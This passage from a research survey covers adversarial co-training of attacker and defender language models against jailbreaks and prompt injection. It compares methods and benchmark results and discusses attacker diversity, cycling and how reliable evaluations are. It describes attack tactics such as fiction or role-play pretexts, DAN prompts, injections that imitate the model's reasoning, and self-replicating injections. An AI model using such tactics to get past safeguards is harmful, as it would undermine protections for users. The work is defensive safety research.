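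Without chat examples, co-training cut attack success by at least 40% on every benchmark compared with training on fixed attacks. With chat examples, the advantage was smaller and disappeared on DAN. All five models answered nearly the same share of XSTest's harmless requests, so over-refusal does not explain the advantage. When both methods used chat examples, each took about three and a half hours to train Llama 3.1 8B, so extra compute doesn't explain the advantage in that case either.

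The model trained on fixed attacks soon gave almost no harmful answers to those attacks, and during training it refused harmful requests more reliably than the co-trained model. A developer who looked only at the training curves would have chosen it, even though it was the worse defense.

All four jailbreak columns come from fixed prompts. Liu and colleagues also ran three attacks that adapt to the model, but they compared the co-trained model only with the original, so these tests don't show whether co-training defends against adaptive attackers better than training on fixed attacks does. PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5 14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, and AutoDAN's fell from 17.0% to 10.5%. An automated multi-turn attacker still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

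In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used separate models as attacker and defender. Their method, AdvGRPO, trains both with GRPO, alternating between them every ten steps. They first trained the attacker alone, because a defender facing an untrained attacker wins too easily to learn much. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the success rate of jailbreaks against Qwen2.5 7B fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest and from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench. The success rate of DAN role-play prompts fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%.

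They suggest that the attacker's narrow range of attacks left the defender weak against DAN. Another co-training method, AdvGame, reduced DAN's success rate to 10.3% on the same model, so co-training does not always leave the defender this weak. Rankings of the methods are unreliable, though, because reported results differ between papers. Bullwinkel and colleagues report a DAN success rate of 36.6% against Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5 7B, while Liu and colleagues report 22.2%.

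### Results over several rounds

In the two-round *Lifelong Safety Alignment* experiment by Wang, Qin and colleagues, training raised the attacker's success rate against the starting defender from 55% to 73%, but its success rate against the final defender was only 7%. Against a fixed model with latent adversarial training, the three successive attackers achieved 39%, 57% and 60% of their goals, so the low rate against the final defender was not due to a weaker attacker.

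The attacker's methods changed as well. Fictional scenarios and role-play made up about a quarter of its successful strategies in the first round and less than 5% in the second. Neutral technical language (24%) and indirect or hypothetical questions (22%) took their place. The defender had evidently learned to resist fiction and role-play, which led the attacker to use other strategies, as co-training is meant to do.

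Protection against one held-out attack arrived late. By a rule-based judge, it succeeded every time against the starting defender, 96% of the time after one round and 38% after two. (A language model acting as judge counted most of the attacks on the starting defender as failures.)

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of training with a 14-billion-parameter attacker and Llama 3.1 8B as the defender. They gave the attacker no examples of jailbreaks. Its reward multiplied two scores, one for getting a specific and convincing answer and one for staying close to the original request, so the attacker got little reward if it drifted to a harmless topic. In each round, the defender trained on the attacks that worked.

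They measured harm with the StrongREJECT score:

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

Here r is 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise, while c and s rate how convincing and how specific the answer is, from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and a fully detailed harmful answer scores 1. The table gives the mean score over two sets of 100 harmful requests for five attacks that the trainers held out. The second column is a control in which the defender went through the same training as in round 1, but on saved PAIR attacks.

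| Attack | Original | Trained on PAIR | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.479 | 0.342 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |

The control, which was trained on PAIR, is an unusually clear example of attack-family overfitting. This training cut PAIR's score by about four-fifths but barely changed the score of PAP, which also rewrites requests in ordinary language. Training on the learned attacks reduced PAIR's score less, but it reduced the scores of TAP, AutoDAN and PAP much more.

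In the first round, the attacker had trained only against the original model, so the result does not depend on the two models training against each other repeatedly. It shows that the learned attacks were better training material than the PAIR attacks. Rounds 2 and 3 test repeated training, but they lack a control in which the defender trains for longer on the first round's attacks.

Broader refusal may also explain part of the gain. The first-round defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44% of the harmless requests in XSTest and 8% of those set in games or fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues point out that jailbreaks often use the same fictional settings. The defender's MT-Bench score also fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

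Meanwhile, the attacker avoided refusal more often, in 51%, 62% and then 76% of attempts, but the average convincingness of the answers it obtained fell from 4.79 to 2.83 and then 2.38 out of 5. Its StrongREJECT score also fell, from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22. The defense therefore appears to weaken if an attack succeeds by avoiding a refusal, but to improve if the attack must also obtain useful harmful content.

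### Does the attacker keep finding different attacks?

Liu and colleagues report that co-training keeps an attacker's attacks varied. They had GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the co-trained attacker used no tactic in more than 30%. They attribute this variety to old attacks becoming less rewarding as the defender changes.

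Co-training alone, however, did not make the attacks more varied. Without the private reasoning step, the co-trained attacker became less varied than the one facing a fixed defender. The Qwen2.5 14B defender from this version still did well, with attack success rates of 4.7% on WildGuardTest and 3.1% on HarmBench, both lower than with the reasoning step. More varied attacks therefore did not reliably produce a stronger defender, at least on these fixed tests.

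Bullwinkel and colleagues found that GRPO made the attacker's prompts less varied. Their attacker came to present almost every harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. They tried two methods that keep the model's choice of words more random, but one had almost no effect on variety. The other changed the wording but lowered the attack success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and most attacks still relied on a fictional or professional pretext. They ran these comparisons against a fixed GPT-4.1 defender, so the narrowing can't have come from co-training.

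The reward helps explain it. GRPO compares each attack with the others written for the same request:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

With a success-only reward, rᵢ is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, while r̄ and σ_r are the group's mean and standard deviation. Each success gets a weight of 1 if eight of 16 attacks succeed, but about 3.9 if only one does. An early lucky success can therefore pull the attacker strongly toward one approach, and the formula doesn't reward attacks for being different.

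*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the narrowing in three co-training runs. The attacker was Qwen2.5 14B, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft. Each run had 12 rounds, and each round updated the attacker twice and then the defender once.

After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. An encoder turned each attack into a vector, and Tava measured the cosine distance between every pair of attacks on the same request. This distance is small when the encoder treats two texts as similar. If d_b(u) is the average distance for request b after update u, the share of the original diversity that remains is

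$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

A value of 1 means that attacks on the same request are as spread out as they were before training. After 24 attacker updates, the three runs had values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender rose from 0–4% to 85%, 58% and 77%. In two of the runs, the value first rose above 1, peaking at 1.41 and 1.66, before falling.

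The measure partly reflects length, because longer attacks tend to have more similar vectors and the attacks grew longer during training. Comparing attacks of similar length gave 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, a smaller but still substantial loss. The measure also does not count how many strategies the attacker uses. In one run, 79% of the final successes presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, but in another only 32% did, and three other approaches were also common.

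Tava had planned to check every four rounds for a clear loss of diversity, defined as a diversity value with its entire 95% confidence interval below 0.75 while the attacker was still effective. All three runs failed this test at rounds 4 and 8. Tava decided to end training at round 12, partly for budget reasons, after seeing intermediate results below the threshold in every run. Diversity was fluctuating and might have recovered, so stopping then could have exaggerated the loss. The reported intervals do not account for the decision to stop at that point.

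A second study makes the early stop less worrying. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) repeated the set-up and added two variants, one with a frozen defender and one with the attacker's learning rate halved. The table gives the remaining diversity and the share of all attacks that succeeded against the original defender.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
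|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success after 12 updates | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.163 |
| Success after 24 updates | 0.837 | 0.673 | 0.534 |

The co-trained attacker stayed varied for longer than the one facing a frozen defender, but both ended with nearly the same diversity. The results at 12 updates support Liu and colleagues' view that a changing defender preserves variety, but the results at 24 updates do not. The half-rate attacker kept more diversity partly because it had learned less.

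Each variant had only one run, so chance may account for some of the delay. The co-trained and frozen-defender attackers already differed after two updates, before the first defender update, and the frozen-defender run had two unusually large early updates. But the gap of 0.395 at update 12 is several times the typical spread among the three earlier runs at that stage.

Tava traces the narrowing mainly to the success-only reward. In all 72 attacker updates from the first study, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. Lone successes contributed about half or more of the positive weight in the first few updates but less than 8% in the last few, so they can't explain why the narrowing continued. Tava did not directly test the reward's effect by changing it. Wallace and colleagues also saw their attacker narrow when it faced a single defender.

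### Have researchers observed true cycles?

In a true cycle, the defender loses resistance to an old attack, and the attacker then returns to that attack. A drop in the current attacker's success rate is not evidence of either step. In the invented game, this rate is 0.1 after every defender update, no matter how long the cycle continues.

*CoDeL* (2026), a study of indirect prompt injection, reports a curve of this kind. Over ten rounds of co-training, the attacker's success rate fell from 0.294 to 0.032. With the defender frozen, the rate rose from 0.273 to 0.662, so the attacker could improve and the defender's updates held it back. But the curve would look the same if the defender had forgotten attacks that the attacker no longer wrote. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw rewards on both sides fluctuate for about 500 steps before settling, which could reflect cycling or just uneven learning.

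A change in the attacker's main method is not enough to show cycling either. Wang, Qin and colleagues saw the attacker shift from role-play to technical language, but they ran only two rounds, too few for it to shift back. They also retrained on all earlier attacks, which should prevent cycling. In Tava's second study, the attacker alternated between hypothetical framing and requests for the content in another format, but the defender was frozen, so changes in the defender cannot have caused the alternation.

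Some results count against cycling, at least in the set-ups tested. If each defender update blocked the attacks that had just worked, new attacks resembling them should have lost their advantage. In Tava's co-trained run, they remained 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks, compared with 13 points when the defender had not changed. However, each defender update lasted only about 12 optimizer steps, which may have been too few to start a cycle. In *CHASE*, every held-out attack scored lower in each successive round on both sets of requests, and in RvB, later versions of the guard blocked more of the earlier jailbreaks.

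*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing a cycle. It studied attacks on AI agents that use tools, and both the attacker and the guardrail learned by revising written instructions rather than by changing model weights. Man and colleagues saved each version of the attacker and the guardrail and tested them against one another. Attacker A5 was the strongest against guardrails D0, D2 and D4, while A3 and A7 were the strongest against D6 and D8. An older attacker could therefore do better than a newer one against a later guardrail, which is one of the conditions for a cycle. A loss of resistance would also require A3 to succeed more often against a later guardrail than against an earlier one. Man and colleagues warn that training against only the latest opponent can reopen old weaknesses, and they kept past opponents in training to prevent this.

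Several groups have measured narrowing in language models whose weights change during co-training, but full cycles remain a prediction for these models. Researchers could look for cycles by saving the attacker and defender after every round and testing every saved attacker against every saved defender. They would also need to retrain each old attacker briefly against the newest defender, since an old method might work again with new wording.

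## Do varied opponents and past opponents keep defenses broad?

Co-training goes wrong when training no longer includes an attack the defender needs to resist, as in the invented game when the attacker stopped writing one of its two attacks. Developers have two main ways to keep the attacks varied. They can train the defender against several different opponents at once, called a population, or they can save opponents from earlier in training and bring them back.

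In both cases the trainer draws the attacker from a pool. If μ gives the probability of drawing each attacker, the defender's problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_A \sim \mu}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A, y_D)\big]$$

A defender that drops an old defense now loses reward whenever the trainer draws an attacker that exploits the gap. Likewise, an attacker that faces a pool of defenders gains less from a trick that works on only one of them. Unlike COPA's stored prompts, saved attackers can also write new attacks in an old style. But the objective averages over the pool, so it gives little weight to attackers that rarely appear and none to attackers outside the pool.

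### GPT-Red's training loop

The largest published use of a population is GPT-Red, the attacker model that OpenAI described in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues trained it mostly on prompt injection. One iteration goes as follows:

1. The trainer picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and one of several defenders.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, usually a single tool response, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
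3. The attacker drafts attacks and tries them on the defender. After each try it sees the result, which can include the defender's actions, token probabilities and feedback from judge models.
4. The attacker submits one final attack, and the trainer discards the practice runs.
5. Automated checks give the attacker zero reward if it broke the rules, for example by changing text that an outsider could not reach.
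6. The defender carries on with its task from the point of the attack, and the trainer updates both models on the outcome.

The attacker earns a reward if a valid attack achieves the goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't do well by abandoning every task that looks suspicious. For jailbreaks, a judge instead scores how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful one. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or answering safely.

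In smaller experiments on direct prompt injection, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose as it found a new strategy, then dipped as the defender learned to resist that strategy. The attacker started with plain attempts to override earlier instructions and only later found new kinds of attack, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning.

Wallace and colleagues also tracked the defender's robustness on held-out tests during these runs. It rose almost steadily and ended higher than when the defender trained against a frozen attacker, even one that could practice on the defender. This is their most direct evidence about whether a defender keeps its defenses, but the score averages several benchmarks, so gains against some kinds of attack could hide a loss of resistance to another.

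### Varied defenders and the attacker's range

According to Wallace and colleagues, training an attacker against many defenders counters the narrowing they saw with a single defender, because the attacker learns to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. They say this works especially well if the defenders resist different types of attack. As evidence, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which they take as a sign that the attacker had learned different strategies for different models.

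However, an attack's failure to transfer is weak evidence that it uses a different strategy. Mitra's jailbreaks also mostly failed on other generations of Gemma, even though the same search produced them all. A direct comparison would train some attackers against one defender and others against nine, with the same amount of training, and count the strategies each group uses.

An attacker trained against one defender can still succeed against others. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a jailbreak attacker only against GPT-4.1, and its multi-turn version succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three other models. An attacker may succeed with a single widely effective trick, but that trick alone is poor training data for a defender.

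Wallace and colleagues also tested saved copies of the attacker against saved copies of the defender, which is the kind of test needed to detect cycles. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so the attacker had not lost its ability to beat old opponents. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender.

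These results show whether the attacker forgets, not whether the defender does. A defender could forget how to resist the first attacker's methods while later attackers kept improving against every defender.

### GPT-5.6 under test

For the full run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a set of earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. It then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed to every production model since GPT-5.2.

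The tests of GPT-5.6 hold out different things, and GPT-Red supplied the attacks in many of them.

| Test | What the test holds out | Who made the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks | The half of a set of attacks that succeeded most often against a defender; GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half | GPT-Red | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% across this test and the next two |
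| New datasets | One whole dataset from each domain, such as web search | Probably GPT-Red | As above |
| Agentic coding | The whole domain | Probably GPT-Red | As above |
| Red-teaming exercise | Scenarios from a public competition in 2025 | GPT-Red, searching afresh against each model | Attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time |
| Human attacks | Attacks from the same competition | People, attacking earlier models | Resisted all of them, after a person corrected one grading error |

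Holding out the stronger attacks tests whether the model can resist harder examples from the same attacker, and the new datasets and coding domain test whether that resistance carries over to new tasks. None of these tests uses a held-out attack family, meaning an attack that searches in a different way. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues say that noise in the tests can prevent any model from scoring 100%.

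The red-teaming exercise was adaptive, because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. It also left out OpenAI's other safeguards, which would make real attacks harder. But the 4% figure is an average over attempts, so an attacker who can keep trying has a higher chance of success. GPT-5.6 had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks and may have learned to recognize patterns in them, in which case a different attacker of equal skill would do better.

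Only the human attacks clearly come from a different source, and they were a static set. People wrote them for models that existed in 2025, and GPT-Red found more working attacks against GPT-5.1 than those people did. The perfect score therefore doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would hold up against people who could adapt to it.

Further tests covered direct prompt injection and compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, which was trained for robustness but not against strong automated attackers. GPT-5.6 did much better on all six benchmarks. On attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, its resistance was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Five benchmarks used attacks from OpenAI's automated attackers, and the sixth, Tensor Trust, used attacks that people wrote for an online game.

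GPT-5.6 is clearly more robust to these prompt injections, but the tests can't show how much of the gain came from GPT-Red or from the variety of defenders that GPT-Red faced. The two models differ in far more than their exposure to GPT-Red, and no version of GPT-5.6 was trained without GPT-Red's attacks.

### Bringing back old opponents

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of history more directly. It studied indirect prompt injection against tool-using agents in seven settings, including banking, travel and shopping. The attacker and defender both started from Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker could plant text several times during one task, revising each injection after seeing how the defender reacted to the last.

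The defender's reward depends on two outcomes:

$$R_D = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{if the attack fails and the task succeeds} \\ -0.2 & \text{if both fail} \\ -1.0 & \text{if the attack succeeds} \end{cases}$$

Finishing the task earns nothing if the attack also succeeds, and giving up costs much less than being hijacked but still earns a penalty.

The current attacker faces the current defender in 40% of the training tasks that include an attack. A saved attacker faces the current defender in 25%, and the current attacker faces a saved defender in another 25%. The last 10% use fixed attack templates. The trainer keeps up to four saved models for each role, so each saved attacker supplies about 6% of the attacked tasks.

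The trainer refreshes the pool during training and favors saved models with high scores. If S is a model's average reward across the seven settings, its weight in the draw for a place in the pool is

$$w_i = S_i - \min_j S_j + 0.01$$

If three candidate attackers have success rates of 40%, 30% and 20%, their weights are 0.21, 0.11 and 0.01, and the weakest would be chosen first only 3% of the time. This saves compute by avoiding opponents the defender already beats. But each success rate dates from when the attacker last played, so an old attacker with a low rate may stay out of the pool even after the defender has forgotten how to resist it.

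Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of this training, running each once. The table gives results in percent. The last two columns show how often each version's own attacker succeeded when it had a chance to inject text.

| Saved opponents used | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed safely | Its attacker against the untrained model | Its attacker against the CoER defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
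| None | 28.48 | 51.73 | 57.40 | 27.40 |
| Old attackers | 27.97 | 52.15 | 58.20 | 27.70 |
| Old defenders | 27.55 | 52.65 | 63.10 | 29.15 |
| Both | 26.37 | 54.09 | 65.65 | 29.78 |

The "CoER defender" is the one trained with both kinds of history, as it was before a later stage of training. History lowered the attack success rate by only 2.1 percentage points, or 25 of 1,187 attacks. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated the first and last defenders three times each, the average gap was similar, at 2.4 points. The two saved models therefore probably differ, but a second training run could easily give a different gap.

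The defender trained with history may also have had an advantage in this test. The test attacker came from the run that used both kinds of history, so that defender had trained against this attacker or very similar ones, while the other three defenders had not. The comparison also did not test the defenders against a series of old attackers, so it does not show whether training with history prevented forgetting.

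The attacker gained more. Practice against old defenders raised its success rate against the untrained model from 57.40% to 63.10%, which fits Wallace and colleagues' view that varied defenders make better attackers. However, old defenders presumably resemble the untrained model more than recent ones do, and the same practice added less than two points against the co-trained defender.

### The gain from good demonstrations

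Most of CoER's protection came from the later stage, in which two stronger models did the training tasks while the saved attackers tried to hijack them. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs in which the task succeeded and the attack failed, and trained the defender to imitate 5,760 demonstrations, about 15% of which involved no attack. The average attack success rate fell from 25.78% to 0.22%, and safe task completion rose from 54.84% to 76.24%.

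A controlled comparison separated the effect of the starting model from that of the demonstrations. All four defenders imitated the same number of demonstrations from the same two stronger models. In the last column, a task counts as broken if any of eight attacks worked, two from each of four saved attackers.

| Starting defender | Attacks faced by the stronger models | One attack (%) | Any of eight attacks (%) |
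|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Fixed | 15.00 | 23.00 |
| Untrained | From co-trained attackers | 5.98 | 11.96 |
| Co-trained | Fixed | 9.01 | 15.00 |
| Co-trained | From co-trained attackers | 0.25 | 4.97 |

Co-training gave the defender a better start and produced attacks that drew out more useful demonstrations. The saved attackers may help more as a source of these demonstrations than as opponents during reinforcement learning. But they all came from the run with history, so we can't tell from this comparison whether attackers from a run without history would have worked as well.

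The 0.22% figure also comes from CoER's own attacker. Zhang and colleagues trained that line of attackers further against the finished defender, and its success rate never exceeded 0.59%. GPT-5.4, an outside attacker, succeeded far more often on the AgentLAB benchmark, where it wrote the injections and could revise each one once. Its attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time against the untrained model, 15.8% after co-training and 14.1% after the demonstrations.

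The demonstrations removed almost all of the in-house attacker's remaining success but made little difference against GPT-5.4. They did help against fixed attacks from other sources, cutting the attack success rate on the harder version of InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected instructions, from 17.35% to 1.97%. AgentLAB also uses attack goals that were absent from training, so the gap may come from unfamiliar goals as well as an unfamiliar attacker. Either way, a model can block nearly all attacks from its own training pool and still be substantially vulnerable to attackers from outside it.

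### Changing the target to push the attacker onward

A developer can also get varied attacks by restarting the attacker several times. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) noticed that an attacker trained against a fixed model keeps exploiting the easiest weakness. After each round, they therefore train the target model to refuse all the harmful prompts found so far, then reset the attacker to its original weights and clear its memory of what worked. The new attacker gets little reward for the old prompts, so it has to look for other weaknesses.

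The developers collect the prompts from every round and train the final model on all of them. The history therefore consists of attack texts rather than saved attackers. Yun and colleagues used five rounds, after which the variety of the prompts stopped growing.

They added this procedure to GFlowNets, a training method that rewards an attacker for sampling many good prompts instead of repeating the best one. Prompts from the combined method succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained on prompts from GFlowNets alone. Prompts from GFlowNets alone succeeded only 0.07% of the time against a target trained on prompts from the combined method. Both methods made the same number of queries to the target. The combined method's prompts evidently covered nearly all the attacks that GFlowNets found alone, and many others.

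The collection was also useful for larger models. Yun and colleagues gathered 1,024 prompts by attacking a 1.5-billion-parameter model and used them to train Llama 3.3 70B. The trained Llama model resisted 99.28% of attacks, averaged over all the methods they compared. When trained on prompts from GFlowNets alone, it resisted 70.51%.

These attacks, short prompts that drew toxic answers from small models, were much simpler than GPT-Red's or CoER's, and the finished defenders were not tested against newly trained attackers. The target's scores on six general tests held up, but none of those tests measured over-refusal. Over-refusal was a risk because some of the prompts that the method counted as attacks were mild questions about whether it is wrong to feel hostile toward others. A model trained to refuse them would be rated safer by the toxicity classifier but would be worse at answering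 reasonable questions.

### Keeping the defender useful

Stronger and more varied attackers give a defender more reason to refuse. *CoDeL*, a September 2026 method for resisting indirect prompt injection, counters this by scoring safety and progress on the user's task separately. Its attacker is a search that uses a language model to propose injections. The search records what has worked on each task and favors injections that the defender is slow to react to.

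At each step, the defender scores +2 for refusing the injected instruction, −0.5 if its response is unclear and −8 if the attack succeeds. It also scores +1.2 for advancing the task, −0.15 for making no progress and −2.5 for wasting the step. Badly formatted actions receive a small penalty. Refusing the injection but wasting the step gives −0.5 in total, while refusing it and advancing the task gives +3.2. A quarter of the training prompts contain no attack.

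The trainer does not simply add up these scores. For each prompt it compares several responses and standardizes each kind of score before combining them:

$$A_j = \sum_k \frac{q_{j,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here q is response j's score of kind k, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that score among the responses. If half the responses score +2 for safety and half score −8, the standardized values are +1 and −1. A penalty of −3 would give the same values. Because safety and progress are standardized separately, the large penalty doesn't make safety outweigh progress in such a case, and the signal about progress is preserved.

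Removing parts of the method shows what the progress score contributes. The table gives results in percent for Qwen2.5 7B on AgentDojo.

| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed safely under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 36.4 | 63.2 | 43.2 |
| Full method | 4.2 | 77.9 | 83.1 |
| No progress score | 11.9 | 57.4 | 49.2 |
| No safety score | 23.7 | 64.7 | 40.7 |
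| Fixed set of attacks | 9.7 | 70.4 | 76.2 |

Without the progress score, the defender completed far fewer tasks and attacks succeeded more often. The score probably improved both usefulness and security because resisting an injection properly includes finishing the task, so such a score would not carry over directly to jailbreaks.

Training against changing attacks also gave better results than training against a fixed set. Against the fixed set, the attack success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero, leaving the defender little more to learn. The full method's defender later limited two kinds of adaptive attack it had not trained on to success rates of 8.1% and 12.4%. There are no results on those attacks for the defender trained on the fixed set, so these rates don't show how much the changing attacks helped the full method's defender resist unfamiliar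 ones.

A low attack success rate is weak evidence of a good defense if the model cannot complete ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested one of the final defenders from Wang, Qin and colleagues' *Lifelong Safety Alignment*. Only 2.36% of adaptive injections succeeded against it, but it completed just 7.64% of the tasks when nobody attacked it, compared with about 80% for CoER. That defender had trained on chat jailbreaks and used a different base model, so it may have been bad at using tools. Wallace and colleagues say their evaluations of GPT-5.6 cover over-refusal, but they report no over-refusal rate.

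### Compute and attacks outside the pool

Larger pools take more compute, but the amount varies widely between methods. Yun and colleagues' repeated repairs added 1 hour 18 minutes, or about 6%, to a 22.5-hour run. CoER used 56 GPUs for co-training, 16 of which ran the saved opponents. GPT-Red took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning OpenAI uses to turn a pretrained model into a recent GPT-5 product.

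Few developers could afford that, and OpenAI did not treat it as a substitute for other testing. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it also spent more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many harmful requests. That is about as much computing as 1,000 A100 chips do in 29 days.

More compute does not help with an attack family that no opponent tries, and neither do more saved copies of past attackers, which only preserve attacks they have already made. CoER's attackers were all built from one base model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers built on other models might expose weaknesses that these miss. The attackers' instructions also listed six promising approaches, which could have steered them toward similar injections.

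GPT-Red's pool has gaps too. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red less on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks than on text-based prompt injection, and each injection could change only one tool response or a limited set of files. In the jailbreak training, a filter rejected prompts that did not look like plausible user conversations. It would presumably reject most of the garbled suffixes that GCG produces, so a defender could do well in this training without learning to resist GCG. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find new classes of attack that GPT-Red does not cover.

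The attacker can sometimes reveal such a gap itself. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-Red had found injections that made simulated agents copy the planted text into their own emails and files. OpenAI said it would train future models to resist them.

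## How well do current models resist unfamiliar attacks, and how reliable are the scores?

OpenAI continued to train its models against GPT-Red after GPT-5.6, and released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, describes two jailbreak tests that included attackers not used in training. Both tested the model without the classifiers that help block harmful requests in OpenAI's products.

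### Jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra

The first test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models such as GPT-Red. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI says Astra's refusal rates were high. In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

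Comparisons on such a fixed set probably overstate the improvement. The attackers were told to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says it expects those models to score lower. Jailbreaks fitted to one model often fail on another, as Mitra found with Gemma, so a new model may refuse some of them without being harder to attack. A pooled score can also hide a difference between the two attackers. A model that refused 100% of prompts from the familiar attacker and 83% from the held-out one would score 91.5%, the same as a model that refused 91.5% from each.

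The second test uses adaptive attackers, which talk to the model over several turns and change strategy in response to its answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. Astra did better than earlier models, and OpenAI says these attackers were held out and quite different from those used in training. This is stronger evidence of broad protection, because the attackers could adapt to whichever model they faced. But they came from OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises, so they may share tactics with its training attackers.

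Jailbreak resistance then got worse in the next release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that OpenAI saw regressions in both new models and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. If the adjustment made the models refuse more kinds of request, it could lower the attack success rate without restoring the lost resistance.

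### Filters can hide a model's weaknesses

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why a model needs testing without its classifiers. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested several versions of the model with different safeguards. An early version with the classifiers turned off rarely refused the requests in SecureBio's benchmark, which ask for help evading biological screening. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had not behaved this way. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

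Every version with the full production safeguards refused every time, so testing only the complete product would have given the same perfect result before and after the repair. The benchmark measures refusals rather than resistance to jailbreaks, but filters could hide a weakness to jailbreaks in the same way.

Filters also miss some attacks, which may differ from those that a trained model misses. Xu and colleagues separately tested circuit breakers and Hidden State Guard, a filter that reads a model's activations on a prompt and can block the prompt before the model answers. The table shows how much each defense reduced the success rates of five attacks on Llama 3 8B, as a percentage of the original rate.

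| Attack | What it does | Circuit breakers | Hidden State Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Searches for text that makes the model begin by agreeing | 90 | 100 |
| GPTFuzzer | Varies ready-made jailbreak prompts | 87 | 100 |
| Multijail | Translates the request | 78 | 49 |
| CodeAttack | Turns the request into code | 29 | 100 |
| ActorBreaker | Leads up to the request over several turns | 24 | 46 |

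A product with both defenses would probably do very well against CodeAttack, but little of that protection would come from training. Its score would therefore be weak evidence about attack-family overfitting in the model itself. Both defenses are weak against ActorBreaker, so combining them might not help much against that attack.

### Prompt injection over repeated attempts

GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in OpenAI's automated tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also resisted 99.99% of direct ones. These figures are averages over single queries. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

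$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Astra's failure rate of 0.21% per query would give an attacker about a 3% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not, because some tasks are easier to attack than others. If all the failures came from a few tasks that always failed, repeating an attack on the same task would not improve the attacker's chance of success.

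Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran an outside check with 1,810 injections selected from its own collection. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra with its safeguards on, and in 27.0% against Sol.

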